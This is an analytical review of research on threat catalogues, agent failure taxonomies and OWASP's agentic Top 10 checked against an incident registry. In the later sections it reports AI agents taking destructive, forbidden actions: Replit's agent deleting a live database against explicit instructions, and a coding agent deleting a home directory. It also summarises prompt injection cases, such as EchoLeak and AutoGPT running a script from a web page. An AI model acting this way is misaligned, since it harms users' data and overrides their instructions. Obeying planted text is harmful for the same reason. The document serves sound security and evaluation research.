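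A catalogue could help a team find more real threats, choose better controls (safeguards) against them, put those controls in place, and suffer fewer incidents. Success at one of these four stages doesn't guarantee success at the next, because a team can find a threat but choose a useless control, or choose a good control but never build it.

### Fifteen air traffic professionals

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports a direct test in air traffic management, comparing professionals who assessed risks with and without catalogues. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) and *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) describe the experiment more fully.

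In May 2014, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies spent two days on the security of a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch an airport through cameras and sensors instead of a window. The researchers gave them a list of assets to protect. Each participant then worked alone, using the same method, to identify threats to those assets and choose security controls.

The experiment used two catalogues. One, written for air traffic management, had 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. The other, a general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, had 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. Five of the nine participants with security experience worked without a catalogue. The other four, and all six participants without security experience, received one of the catalogues.

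Independent industry experts rated each participant's threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They gave a 2 to threats that were not specific to the tower and a 4 to threats that were. Counting threats would have been meaningless, because participants could copy as many as they liked from a catalogue.

| | With a catalogue | Without a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 4 people: threats 4.12, controls 3.75 | 5 people: threats 2.80, controls 2.80 |
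| No security experience | 6 people: threats 2.50, controls 2.50 | No such group |

Among people with security experience, those with a catalogue scored much higher for both threats (p = 0.02) and controls (p = 0.03).

The 2015 paper emphasises a different comparison, between non-experts with catalogues and security experts without them. Its abstract describes their results as "of the same quality". The averages of 2.50 and 2.80 do not differ significantly, but with so few people, the test could miss even a large real difference. Labunets and colleagues also report an equivalence test, which did not rule out a gap of more than 0.7 points, and they call the comparison inconclusive.

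No non-experts worked without a catalogue, so even a proven tie would not have shown that the catalogues helped them. Non-experts might have scored 2.50 without one.

The result for security experts is more encouraging, but it comes from comparing four people with five. The researchers don't explain how they divided the nine, so the more able experts may have ended up with the catalogues. The ratings were also somewhat unreliable. On a scale where 1 means the assessors ranked everyone in the same order, their agreement was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls. The assessors expected more from the professionals than from students in a related experiment, so they apparently knew which group they were marking. The researchers don't mention trying to hide who had used a catalogue, and phrases copied from one could have revealed it.

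Small experiments in this field have misled people before. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a 2013 experiment in which a visual method of risk assessment was more effective for identifying threats than a textual one. When researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods were equivalent.

### Why users' opinions are a poor guide

In the related experiment, 18 master's students worked in pairs, and the researchers randomly gave each pair one of the two catalogues. Students rated the usefulness of the catalogue they used, and the air traffic catalogue scored higher than the general one (3.64 against 3.07 out of 5). But the quality of the students' work did not differ significantly between the catalogues. Average quality was slightly higher with the air traffic catalogue for threats and with the general one for controls.

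The pattern was reversed among the professionals with security experience. Those with a catalogue did much better work, yet they rated the method's usefulness for finding threats at 3.64, compared with 3.77 among those without one. In both experiments, a survey of users would have given the wrong impression of how much the choice of catalogue, or having one at all, affected the results.

### How much do STRIDE users miss?

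STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six threat categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and looks up which categories apply to each part. The analyst then works through Microsoft's trees of example threats and records the ones that apply.

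*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how well 57 master's students found threats using the technique. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers that had no security mechanisms yet. On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision was 81%, but recall was 36%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and precision and recall were slightly lower, at 76% and 31%.

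Individual teams' results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Conversations with the students suggested that they had little idea how much they had missed, so working through a list may make an incomplete analysis feel finished.

These figures don't show whether STRIDE helps, because no team worked without it. Also, a threat counted as correct only if it matched an example in STRIDE's trees, so a real threat outside them would have counted as a mistake. This probably happened rarely. In the repudiation category, which had the most mistakes, the common problem was that threats were vague or unrealistic. But the 36% is a share of the threats in STRIDE, not of everything that could go wrong with the system.

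The instructions that come with a taxonomy also affect how well people find threats, so a trial tests them as well as the categories. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) randomly assigned 27 teams of master's students to one of two versions of STRIDE. Fourteen teams examined each part of a home monitoring system separately, and thirteen examined pairs of parts that exchange data. Recall was 62% for separate parts and 49% for pairs, a statistically significant difference, and precision was 60% for both.

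In this experiment, a threat counted as correct only if the team also put it in the right STRIDE category. Even trained analysts often disagree about which category a threat belongs in, so the scores may understate how many real flaws both groups found.

Counting threats can also miss differences in their importance. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts more emphasis on risk, in two industrial case studies. Participants using either method found the same number of threats in a given time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

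### From a threat on paper to a safer system

Evidence that catalogues lead to better controls is mixed. In the third year of their STRIDE study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that teams wrote before and after the analysis. The teams had at first assumed that users would log in somehow, but afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. However, there were only four teams and no comparison group, and people often do better on a second attempt at the same problem. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which designers who used security patterns (reusable solutions to common problems) did not produce more secure designs.

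A chosen control may never be put in place. The Dutch national cyber security centre lists systematic follow-up on threat modelling results among the challenges that organisations face (NCSC, 2025). To measure actual changes, researchers would have to return months later and check which controls were in place.

None of these experiments measured whether catalogues reduce incidents, which would require far more teams. Suppose 10% of teams suffer a serious incident each year and a good catalogue would halve that rate. A one-year trial would need more than 400 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

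Downloads, citations and surveys of use are much easier to collect than these measurements but, as with CAPEC, can't replace any of them. Someone can download or cite a list without ever applying it. A survey may establish that a team worked through the list, but not what it would have found without the list. People may also use a list because a customer or employer requires it.

Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that the company has had documented methods of threat modelling since 1999 and that they have been effective at finding flaws. His testimony is informed, because he worked on those methods, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that Microsoft had never published figures on the effectiveness of STRIDE, its threat catalogue.

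Comparing incident figures with survey data on adoption doesn't show whether security methods work. Labunets cites a 2015 survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers in which 91% of companies had adopted a risk-based security method. Average losses from incidents had fallen by about 5% in a year, while security budgets had grown by 24%. Losses might have risen sharply without those methods, or they might have fallen just as much.

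### Agentic lists and AI assistants

Two recent studies bring AI into threat modelling, but neither compares defenders who have a list with defenders who don't.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the study closer to AI agents, analyses the security of the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for payments made by AI agents. Its researchers built a catalogue of threats based on MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agentic AI. They then analysed the same protocol with STRIDE-GPT, an AI tool, and checked how many of the catalogue's threats the tool produced. A threat counted as a full match if it covered the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and the relevant conditions, and as a partial match if it missed or generalised a detail specific to the protocol.

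The researchers also looked for threats that STRIDE-GPT found and their catalogue lacked, which is a useful check on completeness. But both analyses used the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have increased the agreement. Agreement between a catalogue and an AI tool also doesn't show that either would help a team protect a payment system.

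*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) reports what practitioners thought of an AI assistant for assessing the security of forestry machines. They could ask it, for example, which ATT&CK techniques relate to spoofing a drone. Nine participants said a risk assessment written by the assistant lacked information, although six considered it useful overall. These are opinions, and the air traffic experiments suggest that opinions about usefulness can differ from the quality of the work.

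### Does a list narrow attention?

A team that works through a list may stop looking for anything else. If so, a catalogue could help the team find more threats but make the team more likely to miss unusual ones.

The comparison of the two STRIDE versions offers some evidence that people find more threats of the kinds a list prompts them to consider. Each version has a table that prompts analysts to consider certain categories. Tampering makes up 15% of the prompts in the version for separate parts, but only 4% in the version for pairs. For denial of service, the shares are 15% and 11%. Teams that examined separate parts found significantly more correct threats in exactly these two categories. This is not evidence that people find fewer of the threats a list omits.

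The diagram can also influence what people try to protect. After using STRIDE, some students in Scandariato and colleagues' study wrote requirements about protecting the data stores shown in the diagram rather than the information itself, which might also be at risk elsewhere, such as on a journalist's laptop.

In the air traffic experiment, a participant without a catalogue said that people using the general one got lost in it and kept returning to "the same two or three items". This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that even a very long list can narrow attention. An assessor explained one participant's mark of "excellent" by noting that nobody else had listed the loss of safe separation between aircraft, a threat specific to air traffic. Ten of the fifteen participants had a catalogue, so at least nine of those ten missed that threat.

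Labunets and colleagues interviewed 20 air traffic experts, some of whom recommended limiting the problem by brainstorming first and using the catalogue afterwards to check for gaps. That order seems sensible, but the researchers' experiment did not compare it with using the catalogue first.

To test whether a catalogue narrows people's search for threats, an experiment needs a group working without the catalogue and some flaws the catalogue doesn't cover. The STRIDE studies had neither. The air traffic study had a group without a catalogue, but its assessors gave each person overall marks, which can't show whether people missed threats outside the catalogue.

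### A trial for an agentic taxonomy

Researchers could run such a test on an agentic taxonomy such as OWASP's list. They would first write a detailed design for one agent, perhaps an assistant that reads a company's email, looks up invoices and pays suppliers. They would then plant 20 flaws in the design. Twelve would fit the list, such as the agent treating text in an invoice as an instruction. The other eight would be serious flaws that the list doesn't cover, such as a payment limit that applies to each transfer but not to the daily total.

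Two people who had not planted the flaws would independently decide which ones the list covers, and the researchers would replace any flaw the two disagreed on. The researchers should then run a pilot with teams that don't have the list, to check that the flaws it covers and the flaws it omits are about equally hard to find. Otherwise, a low score on the omitted flaws could simply mean that they were harder.

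The researchers would randomly assign teams to two groups, balanced for security experience. One group would receive the taxonomy and the other would receive general security guidance of similar length, so that any difference would not come just from having something to read. Both groups would get the same training and time. Many participants may already know a public list, so the researchers should also record how familiar each team is with it.

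Every team would describe the flaws in its own words and propose, say, five changes to the design. An editor would remove the taxonomy's category names and other phrases from the teams' reports. Two scorers who don't know which group each team belongs to would then independently match the reports to the planted flaws. They should not require the right category, since the aim is to measure whether teams find flaws. If a team found a real flaw that nobody had planted, a separate panel would decide whether it deserved credit.

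The scores for flaws inside and outside the list should stay separate. Suppose the average team produced these invented results:

| | Found inside the list (of 12) | Found outside the list (of 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the taxonomy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Without it | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Teams using the taxonomy found more flaws in total but half as many of those outside it. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the flaws are and how often each kind occurs in real agents. The researchers should therefore rate the severity of the planted flaws before the trial starts. They should also report false alarms, which waste developers' time.

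The researchers could test the quality of the controls by building a working version of the agent, making each team's five changes to a separate copy and running the same attacks against every copy. This would replace experts' opinions with a count of attacks that still succeed. It would also penalise a team that found a flaw but chose a safeguard that doesn't work. Measuring which changes companies actually make would require a further study with their own agents, because participants in a trial don't have to justify a budget or release a product.

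The trial would have to be much larger than the air traffic experiment. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, the standard deviation of recall across teams was 25 percentage points. If recall varied as much in the new trial, the trial would need about 44 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points. With fewer teams, a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence about whether the taxonomy helps.

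A parallel trial with AI assistants would be cheaper, because researchers could run the same model hundreds of times with and without the taxonomy in its prompt. The trial would need several agent designs, since repeated runs on one design show only how the model handles that design. The model may also have learned a public taxonomy during training, in which case leaving it out of the prompt would not remove its influence. A newly written taxonomy would allow a cleaner comparison.

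## ATBench and MAST: do raters agree on why an agent failed?

Once an agent is running, a team can also learn from its failures. An analyst reads the agent's trajectory, or trace, which records every step in one run: the user's requests, the agent's messages and tool calls, and what the tools returned. The analyst then gives the failure a label from a taxonomy, and the team counts these labels to decide what to repair. The counts will mislead the team if analysts disagree about why the same run failed.

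Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's name at step 3. At step 9 it searches for that name and finds nothing, and at step 10 it guesses an account number instead of asking. The money goes to a stranger at step 15, and the payment tool reports success. An analyst could blame the misreading, the guess or the lack of a check before payment, because correcting any of them would have prevented the loss. The trace also contains no error message to start from. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems (not the threat-modelling framework of the same name), found that about 75% of failures produced plausible but unusable output without any visible error.

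*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree. Three people with at least five years' experience in AI separately read 289 traces and marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16% were marked by all three people and 56% by only one. Some of this disagreement may reflect how thorough each person was, since they could mark any number of steps. But the paper argues that several answers can be right. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

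### ATBench: matching an answer key

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this disagreement by using three separate questions about each unsafe trajectory and allowing one answer to each. The benchmark tests whether AI models can recognise and diagnose unsafe behaviour in 1,000 computer-generated trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. To check the labels, three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories using the written definitions.

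| Dimension | What the rater must identify | Categories | Average match with the answer key | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The earliest factor that made the run unsafe | 8 | 84.7% | 82–86% |
| Failure mode | The main unsafe behaviour | 14 | 67.3% | 60–72% |
| Harm | The main consequence | 10 | 84.7% | 80–88% |

These figures measure how often each student matched an answer key, not how often the students agreed with each other. On failure mode, one student matched the key on 35 of the 50 trajectories and another on 36. Those two could have agreed with each other on as few as 21 trajectories, if they made their mistakes on different ones, or as many as 49, if all but one of their mistakes were the same.

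The figures also include matches that would occur by chance. Correcting for these would give about 0.82 for risk source, 0.65 for failure mode and 0.83 for harm if all categories were equally common, which they rarely are in practice. Failure mode would still be the hardest dimension.

In one trajectory, for example, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a verification step and post an unverified summary on the chat platform Discord. A rater can identify the hidden text as the source, but at least three failure modes seem to fit: acting without confirmation, departing from a required procedure, and providing unverified information. Raters are supposed to choose the behaviour most central to the chain of events, which leaves much to judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single label can miss other valid interpretations.

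The answer key also has weaknesses. A program chose the labels first and then generated a trajectory to match them, and five of the paper's authors checked the results. They changed 64 risk-source labels and 67 failure-mode labels, about 13% of each. Yet the students later differed from the corrected key about twice as often on failure mode as on risk source. One reason may be that the five authors only judged existing labels, as Das and colleagues' raters did with ATT&CK.

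Some trajectories are designed so that the agent receives a permission or a piece of data early on and misuses it several turns later. Li and colleagues don't report the students' results for these trajectories separately, so the study doesn't show whether the delay makes labelling harder. ATBench also can't test whether its taxonomy is complete, because the program wrote every unsafe trajectory to fit one of its categories.

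### MAST: agreement among people who shaped the definitions

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) started from traces instead. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts read 150 traces from systems in which several agents share a task, and group the failures they found. A workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four groups. The later version has 14 in three groups:

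- **System design**, such as repeating a finished step or not knowing when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.
- **Verification**, such as finishing without checking the result.

A trace can have several of these labels. To test the definitions, raters independently labelled five traces, compared their answers, and revised, merged or added definitions. After three rounds of this, kappa was 0.88.

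This shows that people can apply MAST consistently, but not that newcomers would do so from the written definitions alone. By the last round, the raters had discussed their disagreements and knew what each definition was meant to exclude, even if the text didn't make it clear. Five traces are also very few for 14 failure modes, because a mode that occurs in none of them is barely tested. Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on systems outside the original set, which is good evidence that the definitions work on new systems, but a test with new readers is still needed.

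Discussion can raise agreement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which classifies the failures of language models, two annotators agreed on 71% of 21 cases before they discussed the definitions. Afterwards they agreed on 88% overall, but the two figures cover different sets of cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 for failures of AI research agents, but that figure comes from the last of five rounds. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) has a better design, because its second annotator practised on separate material and then labelled 150 failures without seeing anyone else's labels.

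Cemri and colleagues also used a language model as an annotator. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 when its instructions included examples and 0.58 when they did not. The gap suggests that the examples supply something the definitions leave out, although a model is a poor substitute for a person new to the taxonomy.

Other researchers now use this method with different models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's original instructions but replaced the model. The new model labeled 88% of conversations as having system-design failures, both before and after training. Coordination failures fell from 68% to 62% with the same training. The training may have left design problems untouched, or the model may apply that label to almost anything. People would have to label a sample of the same conversations to find out which.

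### Other raters, fewer categories

The closest thing to an independent re-test used a simplified version of MAST. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They turned six of MAST's modes into four broader categories. Three people with software engineering backgrounds practised on examples and then labelled every run independently.

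| Category | MAST modes it draws on | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobeying the task specification | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task | 0.72 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 0.69 |

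The raters also chose a primary category for each run and agreed with a kappa of 0.62. That is well below MAST's 0.88, even though they had four categories instead of 14. The comparison is imperfect because Luan and colleagues changed the definitions, and choosing one primary category is a different task from marking every mode present. It still suggests that new raters would agree less than MAST's 0.88 implies.

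The kappa of 0.62 also needs some caution. On average, two raters chose the same primary category for 90% of runs. With that much agreement, kappa would be 0.62 only if the agreement expected by chance were about 73%, so one category must have received roughly 85% of their primary labels. In the final dataset, the largest category has 38%. A fourth annotator set the final labels and could overrule the other three, so either that annotator changed a large share of the primary labels or one of the published figures is wrong.

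Luan and colleagues got more agreement on where the failure began. They told raters to choose the earliest step with a correctable error that was connected to the final failure, and all three chose the same step in 74% of runs. The experts in the study by In and colleagues had no such rule, and their 16% is a share of marked steps rather than of runs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A rule probably helps because it tells raters which of several causes to record, though the others may also have caused the failure.

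The reported agreement on some datasets is complete only because the annotators talked until they agreed. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experts divided the traces among themselves and settled the uncertain ones together. This may produce better labels, but it doesn't measure how often the experts would have agreed independently.

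### Do the categories cover the failures people see?

Agreement studies usually take the list of categories as given. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) also checked whether any categories were missing. They studied systems in which several agents imitate a consultation between medical specialists. A language model described the failures in 720 logs, and two clinical experts combined its descriptions into a codebook of ten failure modes, including suppressing a correct minority view and giving too much weight to an agent's assigned role.

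Two independent clinical experts then annotated 360 other logs without seeing each other's answers. They found no failure outside the codebook, and their average kappa was 0.76. If they would have noticed any new kind of failure, probably no more than about 1% of such logs contain one. But these logs came from the same six systems and sets of medical questions as the logs used to write the codebook, so a new system could fail in other ways. The experts were also working from a list of ten failures, and may have forced new kinds of failure into its categories or overlooked them.

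Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, reduced the second problem by having three annotators describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates between agents before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers could then match 93.4% of these descriptions to a specific label in the taxonomy and 98.1% to one of its six broad categories.

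These percentages are lower than the medical audit's apparent 100%, but they are more convincing evidence of completeness because people could easily have described something that did not fit. However, the researchers did the matching themselves, and they do not say whether they kept the 200 debates separate from those used to build the taxonomy. A stronger test would combine the two designs, using blind descriptions of failures from systems the taxonomy's makers had never seen.

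Outsiders can also reveal gaps in a taxonomy when they try to use it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three observed failures to MAST. Two fitted, but the third, in which agents drifted towards a middle value, did not fit any single mode cleanly. The paper chose mode 2.4 as the closest and described it as agents interpreting the same target differently. MAST defines mode 2.4 as withholding information, and simply counting the failures covered would not have revealed this misreading.

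### Hard categories, and what merging them does

Raters seem to agree more when they can check a label against something in the record. In *AutoResearch*, raters found it easier to agree that an agent's code contradicted its report than to agree on failures that required judging the agent's thinking. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judging whether agents had properly established shared information reached a kappa of only 0.40. ATBench's failure modes pose a similar difficulty, and so does CWE, where labellers must separate a root cause from its consequences.

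The medical audit complicates this pattern. Three experts had an average kappa of 0.63 in a separate check of 400 cases. Zhu and colleagues describe agreement as relatively low for two categories that need clinical judgement: unsupported factual claims and failure to use specialist knowledge. But the kappas for these categories were 0.72 and 0.71, both above the average, so agreement must have been lower for some of the others.

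When raters often confuse two categories, one option is to merge them. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 failures, choosing one category per failure, and agree on 80. If 12 of their disagreements are between "repeated a step" and "did not know when to stop", merging these categories raises agreement to 92. The count for the merged category will also depend less on who did the labelling. But developers can no longer tell from the label which fix to try. They might fix repeated steps by giving the agent a record of what it has finished, and fix a failure to stop by defining when the task is complete.

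Luan and colleagues merged these two modes, and the merged category was their least reliable. Raters had trouble deciding when a reasonable second attempt became pointless repetition, and merging the modes did not settle this. Luan and colleagues therefore specify that one justified retry, or a retry based on new information, does not belong in the category. If an agent is stuck but not repeating itself, the failure belongs under "unresolved runtime condition".

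Keeping both broad categories and specific labels avoids some of the loss. When Pitre and colleagues' annotators used the taxonomy, their choices overlapped by an average of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific labels. A manager could count the broad categories while a developer reads the specific labels. This works only if the labels that raters confuse belong to the same broad category. In MAST, "loss of conversation history" and "conversation reset" often occur together, but the first belongs to system design and the second to misalignment between agents. A rater who confuses them will also change the totals for the broad categories.

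## OWASP's agentic Top 10 checked against 487 incident records

Cemri and colleagues built MAST's categories from records of failed runs, whereas OWASP relied mainly on experts to write its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Nine months later, the makers of a public registry compared the list with 487 records of agent incidents, and every record they considered in scope fitted at least one category. This result is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, but the registry also contains failures that lists of attacks tend to miss.

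### How OWASP wrote the list

According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners and companies. A review board that included members from NIST (the US standards agency), the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft then evaluated it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, also names banks, regulators and Airbus among the participants in a public consultation.

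The table below condenses the definitions on those slides. The last column gives the incidents that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario named when they announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Code | Category | What happens | Named incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
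| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or passes on access it should not have | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, model or other component | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Crafted input makes the agent write or run unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on | Gemini memory attack |
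| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads across connected agents | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | An attacker exploits a person's trust in the agent to get a harmful action approved | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or malicious agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

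In EchoLeak, a poisoned email extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. In the Replit case of July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

The three leaders write that the entries "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident for four of the ten. For these four, Sotiropoulos's slides describe only hypothetical scenarios, such as a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and causes other agents to shut down the network. Real cases may still exist, because Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 follow-up lists vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agentic risk.

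OWASP calls the list "globally peer-reviewed". Wide review makes the list less likely to omit a threat that experts already worry about, and it can catch unclear wording, but it doesn't show that two readers would file the same incident under the same heading. Some of the praise for the list is also not independent, since the press release quotes Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who sat on the review board, calling it "a thoroughly validated foundation". OWASP describes the research for its 2026 list for language-model applications as grounded in thousands of incidents, which gives that list a more direct link to events.

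The ten categories also overlap. In the AutoGPT case, an agent visited a web page containing instructions to download and run a script, and it followed them. The incident is both goal hijack, because the attacker's text redirected the agent, and unexpected code execution, because the agent ran code it should not have run. Such overlaps are common because, as Help Net Security reports, OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories.

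### What the registry counts

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of agent incidents that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' reports, news and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

The team admitted a record only if they had retrieved at least one source and copied a passage from it that establishes the event or the vulnerability. They set aside 52 leads that failed this rule. The rule excludes rumours, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. Thirty records rely on secondary reports because the original source was unavailable.

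A record can represent one deleted database, one vulnerability or a whole criminal campaign with thousands of victims. The number of records is therefore not a measure of harm. The registry does, however, separate realized incidents from demonstrated ones:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
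| Vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the 487 records, 38% involve realized harm. That figure mostly reflects who publishes, because researchers who report a flaw before criminals use it add a record of a demonstration, while a company that quietly repairs the damage from its own agent adds no record. A few prolific publishers can also shift the results. Ten websites account for just over half of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of those 336, 24% involve realized harm, but the share rises to 31% without one independent research site, which was the source for 75 records, all of them demonstrations of what could go wrong.

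Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest relevant to how they collected and coded the records. Such a company may benefit if incidents seem frequent and easy to classify. They do not exploit this, since they warn readers not to use the counts to estimate risk or rank vendors. But the same team chose the sources, set the scope and wrote the coding rules, and by September it had not started a planned correction process independent of the employer.

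### Two codes for the average record

The team ruled 36 of the 487 records outside the scope of OWASP's list. Most concern systems without generative AI that misperceived their surroundings or planned badly, as a self-driving vehicle might. Each of the other 451 received at least one OWASP code, so incident coverage was 100%.

The records in scope carry 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. One code applies to 101 records, and two or more apply to the other 350. If the codes were spread evenly, each category would include about 96 records, or 21% of those in scope. Kumar and colleagues chart the actual distribution but caution against using it to rank the categories, because the codes overlap and rules generated many of them.

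Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the registry's website, goes further and promotes the data as a way to settle questions such as whether goal hijack accounts for most agent incidents in the wild. The number a search returns would depend on the coding rules and on which incidents people publish. The website carries a warning that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

### Why full coverage proves little

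The procedure made a high score likely in advance, so the score is weak evidence that the list is complete. If 451 representative incidents had all fitted the list in an independent test, it would be safe to conclude that fewer than 1% of such incidents fall outside it.

The registry's admission rules favour OWASP's list. An event qualifies only if it involves something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval of outside material or delegated authority, and OWASP's categories cover the same things. The registry also excludes deepfakes, biased eligibility decisions and manipulated prompts that produce only offensive text. These exclusions suit a registry of agent incidents, but they remove many of the events least likely to fit the list.

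Leaving out the 36 further records also raised the score, since counting them as misses would reduce coverage to 93%. That would be unfair to OWASP if they are mostly vehicle failures, because the list is for software agents. But whenever a record fits no category, someone has to decide whether the list has a gap or the record is outside its scope. The score depends on that decision, so a person with no stake in the result should make it.

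Rules alone supplied the codes for 175 of the 451 records, or 39%. Another 271 have at least one code from the curator's earlier work, and the remaining five have codes that someone set by hand to override the rules. The curator had therefore apparently coded only about 60% of the records in scope before the team applied the rules. Kumar and colleagues do not explain why. The curator may not have got round to the rest, or may have looked at some of them and found no suitable code. In the second case, the rules hid the gaps that a test of completeness should reveal. Someone could find out which happened by coding a sample of the 175 by hand, with "none of these" as an option.

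The rules are also very broad. A record counts as tool misuse if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges, and as a rogue agent case if the agent behaved harmfully outside its intended function or authorised scope. Together, these two rules cover almost anything harmful an agent can do, with or without permission. A record counts as trust exploitation if a person acted on an agent's wrong answer.

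Some of these rules are broader than the definitions on Sotiropoulos's slides. The slides describe trust exploitation as involving an attacker who deceives the user, while the registry requires only that someone relied too much on incorrect output. The registry also counts a criminal's use of an ordinary agent under "rogue agents". Some of the coverage may therefore come from Kumar and colleagues' wording rather than OWASP's. OWASP also applies its own definitions loosely, since its leaders use Replit's agent as an example of a rogue agent although nobody had attacked or compromised it.

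The Replit incident also shows why high coverage is little evidence that the categories are distinct. The agent had the access it needed to delete the database, which suggests tool misuse. It also disobeyed an instruction to change nothing, which suggests a rogue agent. Coverage stays perfect because a record can have both codes, but the two codes don't help a developer choose between tighter tool permissions and better monitoring for disobedient agents.

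The team also sorted the triggers of events in the registry into eight families, including indirect prompt injection, malicious components and an "other" option for triggers that didn't fit elsewhere. Coders put 113 of the 487 records, or 23%, in "other". This suggests that agent incidents are too varied for a short list to fit all of them neatly. It doesn't mean that 23% of incidents fall outside OWASP's list, because a trigger is not the same as an OWASP category.

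A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels. The review could catch mistakes but couldn't measure independent agreement, so Kumar and colleagues do not report a kappa.

Finally, the test was partly circular, because OWASP's leaders cite EchoLeak and Replit, which are both in the registry, as examples of their categories. A fairer test would use only incidents that became public after December 2025. The registry already contains some, since it runs to September 2026. Two people outside the team could code them independently from OWASP's own text, choosing one main category or "none of these" for each. This would measure coverage and agreement together, so broad categories could no longer raise coverage without lowering agreement.

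### Failures without an attacker

The registry is more useful for showing what lists of attacks leave out. In 92 records, nobody supplied a malicious trigger. Of these failures, 87 caused real harm, making up 47% of all realized incidents in the registry. A recent example of this kind is a July 2026 report, included on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page, that an OpenAI coding agent deleted most of the files in an investor's home directory during a cleanup task.

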